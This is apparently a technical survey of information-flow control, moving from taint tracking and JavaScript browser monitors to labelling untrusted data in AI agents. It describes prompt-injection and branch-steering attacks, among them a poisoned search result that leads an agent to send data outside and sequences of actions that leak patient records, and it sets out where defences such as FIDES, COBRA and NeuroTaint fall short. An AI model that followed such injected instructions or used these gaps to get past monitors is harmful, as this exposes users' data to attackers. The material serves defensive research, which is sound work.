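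Many widely used tools would allow this loop because they rely on taint tracking, which marks sensitive data and follows the mark through copying and arithmetic but keeps no pc. Perl and Ruby have taint tracking built in, and several tools for checking phone apps use it. In *Explicit Secrecy*, Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues set out to define what a taint tracker guarantees when it works correctly.

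They start from an older definition by Volpano called weak secrecy. At any point in a run, the assignments and outputs performed so far, without the tests, form a program with no branches. The original program satisfies weak secrecy if every such branch-free program is noninterfering. The loop above satisfies it because each of its branch-free programs prints a fixed series of zeros and ones.

Explicit secrecy replaces the list with a function, which makes sense even for machine code that reads or rewrites its own instructions. Let *f*(*m*) be the public output that the same steps would produce if they started from memory *m*. The program satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such *f* and all possible starting memories $m_1$ and $m_2$,

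$$m_1 =_L m_2 \;\Longrightarrow\; f(m_1) = f(m_2).$$

For simple programs with assignments, conditionals and loops, Schoepe and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree. Here is how explicit secrecy compares with noninterference when `h` is secret:

| Program | Noninterference | Explicit secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| `output h` | fails | fails |
| `if h = 0 then output 1 else output 2` | fails | holds |
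| `if h = 0 then output h else output 0` | holds | fails |
| `output h - h` | holds | holds |

The third program always prints 0. But when `h` is 0, the step it performs is `output h`, and from a memory where `h` is 5 the same step would print 5. So although explicit secrecy is usually the weaker demand, neither property implies the other. (A simple taint tracker would also stop the fourth program, because it doesn't work out that `h - h` is always 0.)

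Explicit secrecy also depends on what counts as a branch. In C, the expression `x ? y : z` equals `y` if `x` is true and `z` otherwise. Explicit secrecy forbids `public := secret ? 1 : 0` if the language's designer treats this expression as computation, because the assignment is then an explicit flow, but allows it if the designer treats the expression as control flow. Schoepe and colleagues leave this choice to the designer. Treating the machine's entire state as data leads to a form of noninterference, while treating all of it as control makes explicit secrecy accept every program.

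The core methods of several taint trackers, including those for Perl and Ruby, have been proved to satisfy the definition, but the proofs cover simplified languages rather than the tools themselves.

### When the programmer is honest

Explicit secrecy is still useful for catching mistakes. Schoepe and colleagues describe a login program that writes each request to a log, password included. Explicit secrecy rejects this program, but accepts it if it removes the password before logging and the policy declares the remaining text releasable. The program then tells the user whether the password was right, which reveals something about the stored password through a branch. Noninterference would require a separate declassification for that answer, but explicit secrecy does not.

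Russo, Sabelfeld and Li argue in *Implicit flows in malicious and nonmalicious code* (2009) that a checker must track implicit flows in malicious code, because an attacker can write a loop that copies a secret bit by bit. An honest programmer has no reason to write such a loop, and they argue that the branches in honest code are often harmless because nobody can use them to leak secrets efficiently. For honest code, they combine tracking of explicit flows with a search for certain graph patterns, which is lighter than full tracking and raises fewer false alarms. They tried this on industrial code for logging and for cleaning up untrusted input, and call the results promising.

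Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) later found that taint tracking was enough for most of the security problems they studied in JavaScript programs, but not for some code that handled private data. King and colleagues' count in Java libraries looks less favorable to taint tracking because most of the real flows were implicit, although their severity is unknown.

The argument assumes that no part of the program is malicious, which is hard to establish for a web page that loads scripts from other sites. It also relies on the leak being inefficient, but even an inefficient leak can reveal a small secret. In the clinic program, `if ill then flag := 1` reveals the whole diagnosis at once, even if the programmer meant no harm.

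An attacker can also exploit honest code by choosing its inputs. Suppose an auction site keeps a reserve price secret and runs

```
if bid >= reserve then output "accepted" else output "too low"
```

Each test bid can halve the range of possible reserve prices, so 20 bids are enough to find any whole-number price below a million. A password check is safer because a wrong guess rules out only one password, but both programs satisfy explicit secrecy.

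Honest programmers sometimes copy data through branches, too. A routine that converts text to another alphabet might test each character and append a constant, as in `if c = "a" then out := out + "α"`, and so on for every letter. The output is the whole text in another script, but every character comes from a constant in the program, so a taint tracker marks none of it as secret.

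## Runtime enforcement for JavaScript in the browser

The main test of dynamic enforcement has been JavaScript, the language web pages use to run code on a visitor's computer. A page often combines its own scripts with others from advertisers, statistics services and code libraries. *Information-flow security for JavaScript and its APIs* (Hedin, Bello and Sabelfeld, 2016) gives the example of a loan calculator whose scripts need the user's income to work out a repayment but may have no good reason to send it anywhere.

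Browsers restrict what scripts can access, but not what they do with it. Under the same-origin policy, a page can load another provider's script in a separate frame, which isolates it, or include it directly, which gives it the same privileges as the page's own code. The policy also limits which servers a script can contact, but it lets scripts fetch images from anywhere, so a script can leak data by hiding it in an image's address. A newer standard, the Content Security Policy, lets a page list the scripts it will accept, but Bichhawat points out that it places no restriction on those scripts once included. Even a respectable provider can become a threat. In June 2014, attackers took over a Taboola widget and used it to redirect Reuters readers to another site.

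### Why static typing fails here

Besides fetching or assembling code while the page is running, a script can change the shape of an object by adding or removing fields at any time. In the examples below, `h` is secret:

```
o = {};
if (h) { o.q = 0; }
```

The value of `o.q` is a constant, but whether `o` has a field called `q` reveals `h`. Exceptions cause a different problem:

```
l = true;
if (h) { throw 0; }
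l = false;
```

If code elsewhere catches the exception, `l` ends up equal to `h`, although neither assignment is inside the conditional. Hedin and colleagues show that even an addition can contain a branch:

```
l = false;
x = { valueOf:  function () { return h ? {} : 1; },
      toString: function () { l = true; return 1; } };
x + 1;
```

To add 1 to an object, JavaScript first calls the object's `valueOf` function. If that returns an object instead of a plain value, JavaScript calls `toString`. Here it calls `toString` only when `h` is true, so the addition copies `h` into `l`. A static checker would have to work out which functions every `+` in the program might call, while a monitor can look at the actual objects.

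### JSFlow

*JSFlow* (2014) introduced an interpreter that tracks labels through all of ECMAScript 5, the version of the language then in general use, except its optional strict mode. The interpreter is written in JavaScript, so it can run inside a Firefox extension or on a server. According to Hedin and colleagues, it passes all the standard-compliant, non-strict tests in Mozilla's test suite that the Firefox and Chrome engines pass.

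JSFlow labels every value, the existence of every field, and the structure of every object. A script may add a field `q` to an object `o` under a secret condition only if the structure label of `o` is already high. By default, data is public unless it comes from the user, for example through a form.

JSFlow handles implicit flows by combining a pc with the no-sensitive-upgrade rule. It pushes a label onto the pc stack both at conditionals in the script and whenever the interpreter itself branches on a labelled value. In the addition example, whether the interpreter calls `toString` depends on `h`, so `toString` runs under a high pc and JSFlow stops the program at `l = true`.

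Exceptions have their own label, which limits how high the pc may be when a script throws one. While this label is low, JSFlow stops the program at `throw 0`. The programmer can raise the label in advance, but JSFlow then treats the code that follows as running under a secret condition and stops the program at `l = false` instead. Early returns and jumps out of loops work the same way.

Library functions need separate treatment because the browser's built-in code doesn't track labels. JSFlow calls the built-in `toLowerCase` and labels the result. The array function `every` is harder because it applies a test to each element until one fails, so reaching the third element reveals that the first two passed. JSFlow therefore runs this loop itself and raises the pc after each test.

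Under no-sensitive-upgrade, harmless scripts may need upgrade annotations to avoid being stopped. JSFlow's annotations can copy a label from another value. For example, `l = upg false to h` gives the new value of `l` the label of `h`. *Inlined Information Flow Monitoring for JavaScript* (Chudnov and Naumann, 2015) reports that discouraging experience with JSFlow led to the hybrid design in *Value-sensitive Hybrid Information Flow Control for a JavaScript-like Language* (Hedin, Bello and Sabelfeld). The hybrid monitor runs a static analysis during execution to predict which variables a secret branch might write, and raises their labels before the branch runs. If the analysis misses a variable, no-sensitive-upgrade still stops the unsafe assignment, so an imperfect analysis doesn't make the monitor unsound.

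Hedin and colleagues also used JSFlow to study real loan calculators. Some kept the user's figures in the browser, some sent them to the site's own server, and others passed them to third parties.

### The WebKit monitor and the end of a branch

*Information Flow Control in WebKit's JavaScript Bytecode* (Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues, 2014) describes a monitor added to WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser. WebKit compiles a script into simple instructions called bytecode, then interprets them. The monitor adds a 64-bit label to every register, object field and other storage location. Each bit stands for one web domain, such as google.com, so the monitor can join two labels with a single bitwise "or".

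Bytecode has no blocks, only jumps, so the monitor can't restore the pc at a closing brace. It uses a graph of the possible paths through the code. The immediate post-dominator of a branch is the first instruction that will run whichever way the branch goes. The branch's influence on the pc ends there. This version of an example by Bichhawat and colleagues shows why braces are a poor guide:

```
1  l = 1;
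2  while (true) {
3      count = count + 1;
4      if (h) { break; }
5      l = 0;
6      break;
7  }
8  day = day + 1;
```

| Line | pc | If `h` is true | If `h` is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | L | runs | runs |
| 4 | becomes H, until line 8 | leaves the loop | carries on |
| 5 | H | skipped | assigns to `l` under a high pc |
| 8 | L again | runs | runs |

Line 5 is outside the braces of `if (h)`, but it runs only when `h` is false. Both paths meet again at line 8, which is therefore the post-dominator. Line 3 keeps its low pc because it runs before the test. JSFlow would allow the `break` only if the whole loop had a high label, so it would treat line 3 as secret too.

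An exception can make two paths meet in a different function from the one that contains the branch:

```
1  function f() {
2      l = 0;
3      try { g(); } catch (e) { l = 1; }
4      return l;
5  }
6  function g() { if (h) { throw 9; } return 7; }
```

The monitor treats the call to `g` as a branch, since it may return normally or jump to the handler. It pushes the current pc, L, onto the stack and marks the entry for removal at line 4. The two sides of `if (h)` meet only after `g` has ended, so the monitor raises the existing entry to H instead of adding another. If `h` is true, `l = 1` runs under a high pc. To avoid analysing all functions together, Bichhawat and colleagues give each function's graph an artificial exit for uncaught exceptions, and compute the graph once, when WebKit compiles the function.

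The monitor uses a stricter form of permissive-upgrade. A partially leaked value may stay in a local register, but the monitor stops the run if the script tries to branch on the value or store it in an object. Austin and Flanagan allowed such values in objects, but this would be unsafe in a browser, where other code can read objects directly. Suppose a script runs `l = 0; if (h) { l = 1; }; obj.a = l`. When `h` is false, `obj.a` holds a public 0 that other code may read. To be safe, the monitor must stop the run in which `h` is true before it stores `l` in `obj.a`.

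Bichhawat and colleagues prove termination-insensitive noninterference for their model of the bytecode interpreter, but only for a single invocation, and a browser invokes the interpreter again for each click or other event. The first version also left out built-in functions and the Document Object Model (DOM), the structure through which scripts read and change the page. Rajani, Bichhawat and others added the DOM and event handling in 2015.

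### FlowFox

In 2012, De Groef, Devriese and colleagues built FlowFox, a version of Firefox that uses secure multi-execution. It runs each script once per label, so it doesn't need to track implicit flows. It assigns labels to the browser functions that scripts call, not to values.

Running several copies of the whole browser would take a lot of computing resources, so FlowFox copies only the scripts and treats every use of a browser function as input or output. The copies therefore share one DOM. Bichhawat and colleagues object that FlowFox treats every write to the DOM as public output, whereas a monitor can label individual parts of the page. By their description, FlowFox could break the loan calculator if the policy made the income secret. Only the low copy could write to the page, so the user would see the repayment for a default income.

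### Rewriting the script

Browser makers change their engines constantly, and a modified engine soon falls behind. Chudnov and Naumann's monitor, JEST, instead rewrites each script before it runs, for example in a proxy server between the browser and the web. The rewritten script contains the monitor's checks and can run in any browser that follows the standards.

JEST replaces each value with an object, or box, that holds the value and its label. It turns `total + price` into a call to a monitor function, which adds the two values and joins their labels. The function call evaluates each operand only once. If JEST repeated the operands in separate expressions for the value and the label, `y++ + price` would increment `y` twice.

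JEST uses no-sensitive-upgrade for implicit flows and finds the end of each branch from a graph, much as the WebKit monitor does. It handles exceptions by saving the pc stack at the start of a `try` statement and restoring it at the end.

The monitor runs in the same page as the scripts it checks, so a hostile script may try to change it. JEST gives the monitor's variables a random prefix and rewrites code passed to `eval` so that the code can't refer to them. It also replaces the browser's functions with versions that check labels before calling the originals.

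JEST supports non-strict ECMAScript 5 except for the `with` statement, and it forbids `eval` from creating variables under a secret condition. Chudnov and Naumann tested it on four small applications of their own: a payment form, an advertisement, a login service and a currency converter. The harmless versions worked after they added one declassification to the payment form and one upgrade annotation to the advertisement. JEST stopped all the malicious versions. These mock-ups contain only the interactions under test, so they give little indication of how many existing sites JEST would break.

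### What the designs cost

The published measurements use different tests and baselines. The figures for JSFlow and FlowFox below come from Chudnov and Naumann. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which appears in the table, translates frequently used code into machine code while the program runs.

| Design | Test | Compared with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSFlow | one benchmark run, including start-up | Node.js with its JIT compiler | 1,680 times slower |
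| JEST | the same run | the same | 15.6 times slower |
| JEST | selected SunSpider benchmarks | the same | 101 to 364 times slower |
| JEST | JSON parsing, from the Kraken benchmarks | the same | about 8 times slower |
| WebKit monitor | SunSpider benchmarks | WebKit without its JIT compiler | 121% more time, or 45% with sparse labels |
| WebKit monitor | scripts that run when nine popular websites load | the same | 29% more time on average |
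| WebKit monitor | JSBench, derived from real websites | the same | 38% more time |
| FlowFox | programs that do a lot of input and output | unmodified Firefox | as little as 20% more time |
| FlowFox | synthetic tests with two labels | the same | up to 200% more time |

FlowFox also used 88% more memory on average. The WebKit monitor appears to have far lower overhead than JEST partly because its baseline is an interpreter with the JIT compiler turned off. On SunSpider, that compiler makes ordinary WebKit much faster, and the monitor can't use it. But on the nine websites, turning the compiler on made ordinary WebKit slower, so 29% is a reasonable estimate of the overhead when loading those pages. This figure excludes the time to fetch and draw a page, which Bichhawat and colleagues say is much longer, and anything the user does afterwards.

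The SunSpider and Kraken benchmarks consist largely of intensive computation, which Chudnov and Naumann call the worst case for their monitor, JEST. They designed JEST to benefit from the JIT compiler, but the compiler sped up only the monitor's own functions, not the rewritten scripts.

The WebKit timings also do not measure compatibility. Bichhawat and colleagues set the monitor to ignore violations during the tests, so the results do not show how many of the nine websites would have stopped.

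### Which flows matter in real programs

Much of this expense comes from implicit flows. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, tested how often it was necessary to track them. They distinguish two kinds, which this example illustrates:

```
found = false;
if (password === "topSecret") { found = true; }
send(found);
```

If the password is "topSecret", the program assigns to `found` under a secret condition, which is an observable implicit flow. With any other password, it skips the assignment, which is a hidden implicit flow.

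Staicu and colleagues studied 56 programs, each with a security problem that earlier work had found. They wrote a policy for each and ran it with a monitor that counted flows without stopping the program. To detect hidden flows, they ran tests under permissive-upgrade and inserted an upgrade wherever the program used a partially leaked value. The last three columns give the average number of operations that a monitor needs to track labels, as a rough measure of its cost:

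| Programs | Policy | Explicit flows only | With observable flows | With hidden flows too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 server modules open to code injection | untrusted input must not reach functions that run text as code | 59,339 | 59,383 | 59,540 |
| 20 server modules that a crafted input can stall | untrusted input must not reach slow text-matching patterns | 210 | 540 | 633 |
| 7 server modules that expose old memory contents | uninitialized memory must not reach the network | 5,740 | 6,007 | 6,084 |
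| 10 browser scripts that identify users or their history | details of the browser must not reach functions that send data out | 5,919 | 19,555 | 20,890 |

(One program accounts for about 99% of the operations in the first row, so the averages there say little about the other 18.)

Taint tracking, which follows only explicit flows, detected the problems in all 46 server modules. Some of the browser scripts also required observable tracking. Browser security rules prevent a script from reading certain data directly, so it has to infer the data from something it can read. For instance, a script can't read the bytes of an image from another site, but it can measure the image's width and branch on the result to learn whether the user is logged in there. Hidden flows occurred in only five programs, and a monitor didn't need to track them to detect any of the problems.

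Once a monitor tracks observable flows, tracking hidden ones adds few operations, but the larger drawback is unnecessary stops. No-sensitive-upgrade would have stopped programs at 5.46 times as many places in the code as permissive-upgrade, and most of permissive-upgrade's alarms were false. Observable tracking also raised false alarms. In one module, untrusted input decides whether the program stores certain constants. If the program later ran one of those constants as code, observable tracking would report an injection, although the attacker couldn't have chosen the constant's text.

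These results support using taint tracking to find bugs of the kinds studied in non-malicious server code. They are weaker evidence that hidden flows are harmless in general. The sample included only problems that earlier researchers had found, so it may lack problems that only a more thorough tool could detect. The tests also took both sides of every sensitive branch in only 54% of the programs, so they could have missed a hidden flow on an untested branch.

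The results don't carry over to hostile code written to evade the monitor. The copying function from the earlier sections defeats observable tracking, which is the naive monitor. The ten browser scripts may well have been malicious, but their programmers had no such monitor to evade. Staicu and colleagues expect that stronger controls would drive attackers to more sophisticated methods, possibly including hidden flows.

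### Whether browsers use any of this

The four systems above are research prototypes, and no major browser appears to enforce noninterference on the scripts it runs. Staicu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that tools with strong guarantees had seen little use in practice.

Researchers disagree about the main obstacle. Kerschbaumer, Hennigan and colleagues, in *CrowdFlow*, blame running time. Their modified browser switches at random between taint tracking and observable tracking, so that many visitors to a page share the work of finding its leaks. Bichhawat thinks the major challenge is that monitors stop programs unnecessarily. A browser would also need a policy for each site, and Chudnov and Naumann call it daunting to write one that covers all the legitimate flows in a large application. In 2015 they thought it unlikely that any such monitor would soon be worth using for general browsing.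 They recommended monitors like theirs for testing and security audits, where a large slowdown can be acceptable, and for sensitive pages that do little computation.

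## When untrusted data decides which action runs

A monitor that keeps secrets out of public outputs can also keep untrusted data from influencing trusted actions. AI agents have made this second use more urgent. In an agent, a language model reads emails, web pages and files, and chooses which functions, called tools, to run. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in one of those sources for the model to follow.

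In an example from Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld's *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, input from an aircraft's in-flight entertainment system must not affect the autopilot, but the autopilot may send the arrival time to the passengers' screens. The labels trusted (T) and untrusted (U) are ordered T ⊑ U, so trusted data takes the place of low data and untrusted data takes the place of high data. Noninterference then requires that two runs whose initial states differ only in untrusted data end with the same trusted values. The fixed-label monitor makes the same check before each assignment, but its pc becomes an integrity pc, which records whether untrusted data decided that the current instruction runs.

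### One message and two trusted actions

Suppose that an agent at the clinic handles incoming mail like this:

```
1  m := read_message();
2  if contains(m, "urgent") then
3      send_alert("duty doctor")
4  else
5      archive("inbox")
```

Anyone can send a message, so `m` is untrusted. Both calls have constant arguments, so no data from the message reaches them, but the sender still decides which one runs.

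If a tool requires trust, a call to it with the arguments $a_1, \dots, a_n$ has to pass this check:

$$pc \sqcup \text{label}(a_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \text{label}(a_n) \sqsubseteq \text{T}$$

The argument labels cover an attacker who supplies the recipient or the text, and the pc covers an attacker who decides that the call happens. Taint tracking, which follows only copied data, checks the arguments alone. Here is how the two checks treat four calls, if both tools require trust:

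| Call | Arguments | pc | Taint tracking | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_alert("duty doctor")`, before line 2 | T | T | allows | allows |
| `send_alert(m)`, before line 2 | U | T | stops | stops |
| `send_alert("duty doctor")`, on line 3 | T | U | allows | stops |
| `archive("inbox")`, on line 5 | T | U | allows | stops |

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of check in an agent system called FIDES. Before a consequential tool call, FIDES joins the label of the tool choice with the labels of the arguments and requires the joined label to be trusted. A language model chooses the tool, so the label of that choice comes from the data the model has read instead of from a visible condition.

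If filing mail does not require trust, the monitor stops the program only when a message contains "urgent". Birgisson and colleagues leave termination out of their definition because it leaks information slowly. For integrity, though, stopping the program is an effect. A stranger can halt the agent by including that word in a message, and a patient with a real emergency gets no alert.

### Why one bit can be too many

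If a program chooses among *n* actions with constant arguments, an observer who sees which one ran can distinguish at most *n* cases, so the choice reveals at most $\log_2 n$ bits. When the choice depends on a secret, this limit is often reassuring, although one bit can be enough to reveal a diagnosis.

For integrity, the same formula limits how much information an attacker can put in. Birgisson and colleagues mention a measure of this kind by Clarkson and Schneider, called contamination, which is the dual of measuring a leak in bits. But the number of bits is a poor guide to the harm, which depends on the worst action available, since an attacker will choose that one. In `if approved then pay(invoice) else hold(invoice)`, where `approved` comes from the supplier's own email, the supplier controls only one bit but can use it to get the whole invoice paid. A choice among 16 folders for a message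 carries four bits and may do no harm.

Repeated choices make this worse. After *k* choices among *n* actions, there are $n^k$ possible sequences, which carry up to $k \log_2 n$ bits. Suppose an agent responds to each message by doing one of four things: attach a patient's records to a draft, address the draft to an insurer, send the draft, or discard it. Sending does nothing unless the draft has both an attachment and an address. No single action can disclose the records, but two of the 64 sequences of three actions do, by attaching and addressing in either order and then sending. Random messages would produce one of these sequences once in 32 tries, while an attacker who writes all three messages can produce one every time. With ten messages there are 1,048,576 sequences, and the messages act as a small program whose instructions are the agent's four actions. Someone who approved each action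 separately might never notice that the sequence discloses the records.

### Forbidding the choice or endorsing it

The strictest response is to apply the check unchanged, so that untrusted data never decides whether a trusted action runs. Some systems do this in advance by rejecting plans that branch on untrusted data. This rule is hard to follow when an agent works through a screen, because it can't know beforehand what a page will look like. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for such agents need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for agents that only call tools with typed arguments. Roughly half of the steps are fallbacks that go unused in a given run.

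A programmer can instead endorse the condition, which declares that the program will trust this one fact about the message:

```
u := endorse(contains(m, "urgent"));
if u then send_alert("duty doctor") else archive("inbox")
```

Now `u` is trusted and the pc stays trusted in both branches. Birgisson and colleagues' monitor allows an endorsement only if the pc is trusted, so that untrusted data can't decide whether the endorsement happens. The endorsed expression must also have the same value as at the start of the run or, for data that arrives later, at the most recent input. If the program had copied other untrusted text into `m` before the endorsement, and this changed the answer, the monitor would stop the program.

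The resulting guarantee is called delimited endorsement. If two runs start with the same trusted data, and every endorsed expression has the same value in both, they must end with the same trusted data. The message can therefore influence the alert only through whether it contains the word "urgent". Any sender can still type that word, but endorsement puts the exception in one visible place, where a reviewer can ask whether a false alert would be acceptable.

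The same monitor can limit the damage from an endorsed choice. It enforces conditions that relate a program's final values to its starting values, for instance that the number of alerts rises by at most one. For programs that produce output as they run, Birgisson and colleagues suggest checking such conditions at each output. A large number of urgent messages would then cause at most one alert.

### Limiting the type of an untrusted value

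Endorsing conditions one at a time is laborious when a language model writes the plan. FIDES can endorse by type instead. A second language model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted text and must answer in a fixed format. Costa and colleagues order the formats by how much information they can carry:

$$\text{bool} \sqsubseteq \text{enum}[\text{"a"}, \text{"b"}, \text{"c"}] \sqsubseteq \text{string}$$

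The label includes the value's type. A bool is true or false, an enum is one of a fixed list of options, and a string is any text. Leaving secrecy aside, the answer to "Is this message urgent?" has the label (U, bool), where U means untrusted. A policy may let this value decide a consequential action, because the sender can influence only one bit, but not a value labelled (U, string).

This limit applies to a single answer. The join of bool with bool is bool, so ten answers still have type bool, although they can carry ten bits, enough to select one of 1,024 sequences. A policy meant to limit an attacker's total influence would have to count the answers as well.

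Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, make a different argument for restricting types. They divide an agent into a quarantined part, which reads untrusted text, and a privileged part, which acts. Only integers, other numbers, booleans and enums may pass from the first to the second for it to read. They argue that these types can't express an instruction, so a prompt injection can't get through. They tested this with three agents:

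| Agent | What the privileged part learns from the untrusted text | Tasks completed, undefended and defended | Successful attacks, undefended and defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | median scores for the reviews' support and relevance, and the number of reviews | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Scheduling meetings (GPT-4o) | a list of time slots | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Fixing software bugs (Claude Sonnet 4) | the number of a file and some line numbers | 49.7%, 14.6% | 94.3%, 0% |

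The first two tasks require little more than scores and time slots. A bug report also explains what is going wrong, and Jacob and colleagues attribute the bug fixer's steep decline to losing that explanation.

The zeros are limited evidence, because every attack was a written instruction, such as a request to create a file called `pipipi.py`, and the privileged part never saw the text. Jacob and colleagues say that security follows from the design and that they measured it only as a check. The tests did not include attacks that use well-chosen numbers to do harm. Someone who writes a bug report can still influence which file and lines the agent concentrates on, and the instruction to stay near those lines is only in the prompt, not enforced by the surrounding code.

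The argument about instructions is also weaker for lists. Numbers can stand for letters, so a long enough list of line numbers could spell out a sentence. These attacks did not test whether a model would decode the sentence and obey it.

### Well-typed but false

A boolean can be wrong even though it can't contain an instruction. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of an agent that trades shares based on social media. An attacker could make the agent sell a company's shares by posting many negative comments about the company. Their shopping agent depends on most reviews being honest, because otherwise the attacker controls the median.

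*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this kind of attack branch steering. The attacker shows the agent something false, such as a fake button, so that the agent takes a harmful path already in its plan.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 101 tasks to measure the problem. On the tests suitable for general-purpose agents, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an agent that chose each action after looking at the screen. Fixing the plan before the agent read any untrusted data only reduced the success rate to 89.5%.

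Their defence, COBRA, also makes each branch safer by fixing in advance what it may do, including the sites it may contact, the tools it may call and the values it may send. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the benchmark and kept 97% of the usefulness of the fixed-plan agent. But Zingrillo and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the constraints in force at that point. In the clinic's program, both calls would satisfy the constraints, so the sender would still choose between them, and COBRA wouldn't establish that the agent had taken the right branch.

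COBRA's checks also miss some false values. Suppose a plan allows a purchase if the displayed price is at most $50. If the checkout request contains only item numbers, COBRA can't verify the total there and has to rely on a model reading the screen. That model may take the price from an advertisement or a review, and the checks would accept it because it is a valid number.

### Looking for the influence afterwards

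When a language model chooses the tool, there is no conditional in the program text to inspect. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to detect such influence from the record of a finished run. Their tool, NeuroTaint, works backwards from each security-relevant call, such as sending an email or running code:

1. It traces which untrusted sources could have reached the call, including sources that the agent stored in memory during an earlier session.
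2. It looks for content from those sources in the call's arguments, whether copied or paraphrased.
3. If it finds none, it replaces one source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call.
4. If the answer is no, it reports that the source influenced the choice.

In one test, a poisoned search result stated that all results had to be sent to an outside address before any code ran. The agent then called a tool that sent them there. The search result could have affected both which tool the agent chose and whether it called one, so NeuroTaint checks whether the call would have happened without that result. This resembles secure multi-execution, which runs a program again with a default input, except that NeuroTaint uses a model to predict what the second run would do.

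Cai and colleagues built a test set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, half of them with real influence from an untrusted source. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real cases and raised 16 false alarms. In 40 of the real cases, the source affected only the choice of action. NeuroTaint found 37 of these, and FIDES, which they used as a detector for comparison, found 17. The comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES protects an agent, because FIDES is designed to block calls during the run.

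The false alarms included all 14 test scenarios in which the call merely concerned the same topic as the source. These results come from agents running on GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the labelled cases. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model blocked some attacks before the call took place. If so, the lower figure reflects those blocked attacks as well as NeuroTaint's mistakes.

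When an audit finds that untrusted data influenced an action, that is not necessarily a fault. An urgent message, for example, should trigger an alert. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to record what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced an action from the evidence that justified it. They also note that neither NeuroTaint nor FIDES had been peer reviewed.

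NeuroTaint's method has two other gaps. It removes sources one at a time, so if two emails both contain "urgent" and either would have been enough to trigger an alert, removing one changes nothing and the tool may attribute the alert to neither. It also starts from calls that took place. A sender can prevent an alert by leaving out the word, and the agent then files the message. Unless filing counts as security-relevant, NeuroTaint has no call to examine and misses the skipped alert, just as the naive monitor missed a skipped assignment.

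## Tracking labels while an AI agent runs

NeuroTaint examines a run after it has finished, when a harmful email may already have gone out. To stop the email, a monitor has to track labels during the run. The monitors for JavaScript had a script to follow, but many agents have no program that anyone wrote in advance. They work in a loop:

1. A language model reads the conversation so far, which starts with the developer's instructions and the user's request.
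2. The model either gives a final answer or asks for a tool call, naming the tool and its arguments.
3. Ordinary code around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model reads the longer conversation, and the loop continues.

The planner is the part of the agent that chooses the next step. No visible condition determines its choice, so the monitor replaces the pc with a context label, which is the join of the labels of everything the planner has read so far. The monitor gives this label to each tool call and each argument that the model generates. Like LIO's current label, the context label rises when the planner reads something, whether or not that data affects the planner's next step.

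### How one email blocks every later action

Suppose that a user at the clinic tells an agent to read today's messages, send the duty doctor a summary and order 40 flu vaccines. Sending and ordering require trust, but reading doesn't:

| Step | Context label | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| the user makes the request | T | |
| the model asks for `read_messages()` | T | allows |
| the tool returns two messages from colleagues and one from a stranger | T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U | |
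| the model asks to send the duty doctor a summary | U | blocks |
| the model asks to order 40 flu vaccines | U | blocks |

The monitor blocks the vaccine order even if the stranger only asked about parking and the order comes entirely from the user's request. The model had read the stranger's message before it generated the order, so the monitor can't rule out that the message influenced the order. The monitor would have allowed the order if the agent had placed it before reading the message. After the agent reads the message, nothing in the loop lowers the label again.

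A less cautious monitor could try to work out which messages influenced the model's response, then have the model rewrite the response from those messages alone. Costa and colleagues say their framework could accommodate this, but they keep the simpler rule.

### Policies and hidden variables in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels data for both trust and secrecy. The label of a tool's result is the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool may read. Before each tool call, FIDES can check two policies:

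- **Trusted action.** A consequential call has to pass the trust check from the previous section. (A policy can exempt some arguments, such as the text of a message.)
- **Permitted flow.** A call that sends data out may run only if everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

For the permitted-flow policy, a secrecy label is the set of people who may read the data, and the join of two labels is their intersection. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, has written to him too. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco}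 and the agent could send the reply.

The permitted-flow policy doesn't stop an attacker from choosing the call, but it limits who can receive the data. For tools that send data, a developer can accept a call that satisfies either policy. A trusted agent may then disclose data at the user's request, while an agent that has read untrusted text may send data only to readers permitted to see it.

FIDES inspects each tool result before the planner sees it. If part of the result would raise the context label, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. In the clinic example, the planner would read the colleagues' messages in full but see only a name in place of the stranger's text, so the context would stay trusted and the vaccine order could go ahead. The planner can pass the name as a tool argument, and FIDES then inserts the stored text and its label.

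Some tasks require a model to read the hidden text. FIDES gives this work to the second model from the previous section, called the quarantined model, and puts its answer into another variable. Willison proposed this division of work in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. Costa and colleagues show how it handles three tasks:

| Task | Steps | What the planner reads of the hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| forward three emails | read the emails; send the variable | nothing |
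| send a summary of three emails | read the emails; have the quarantined model summarise them; send the summary's variable | nothing |
| create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting | read the emails; have the quarantined model answer yes or no; open the answer; have the quarantined model extract the details; create the event | one bit |

An email can still instruct the quarantined model to write an empty summary, and the agent would send it. For the calendar task, the planner has to open an untrusted answer, so it needs the previous section's exception for values of limited capacity.

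### Why FIDES settles for explicit secrecy

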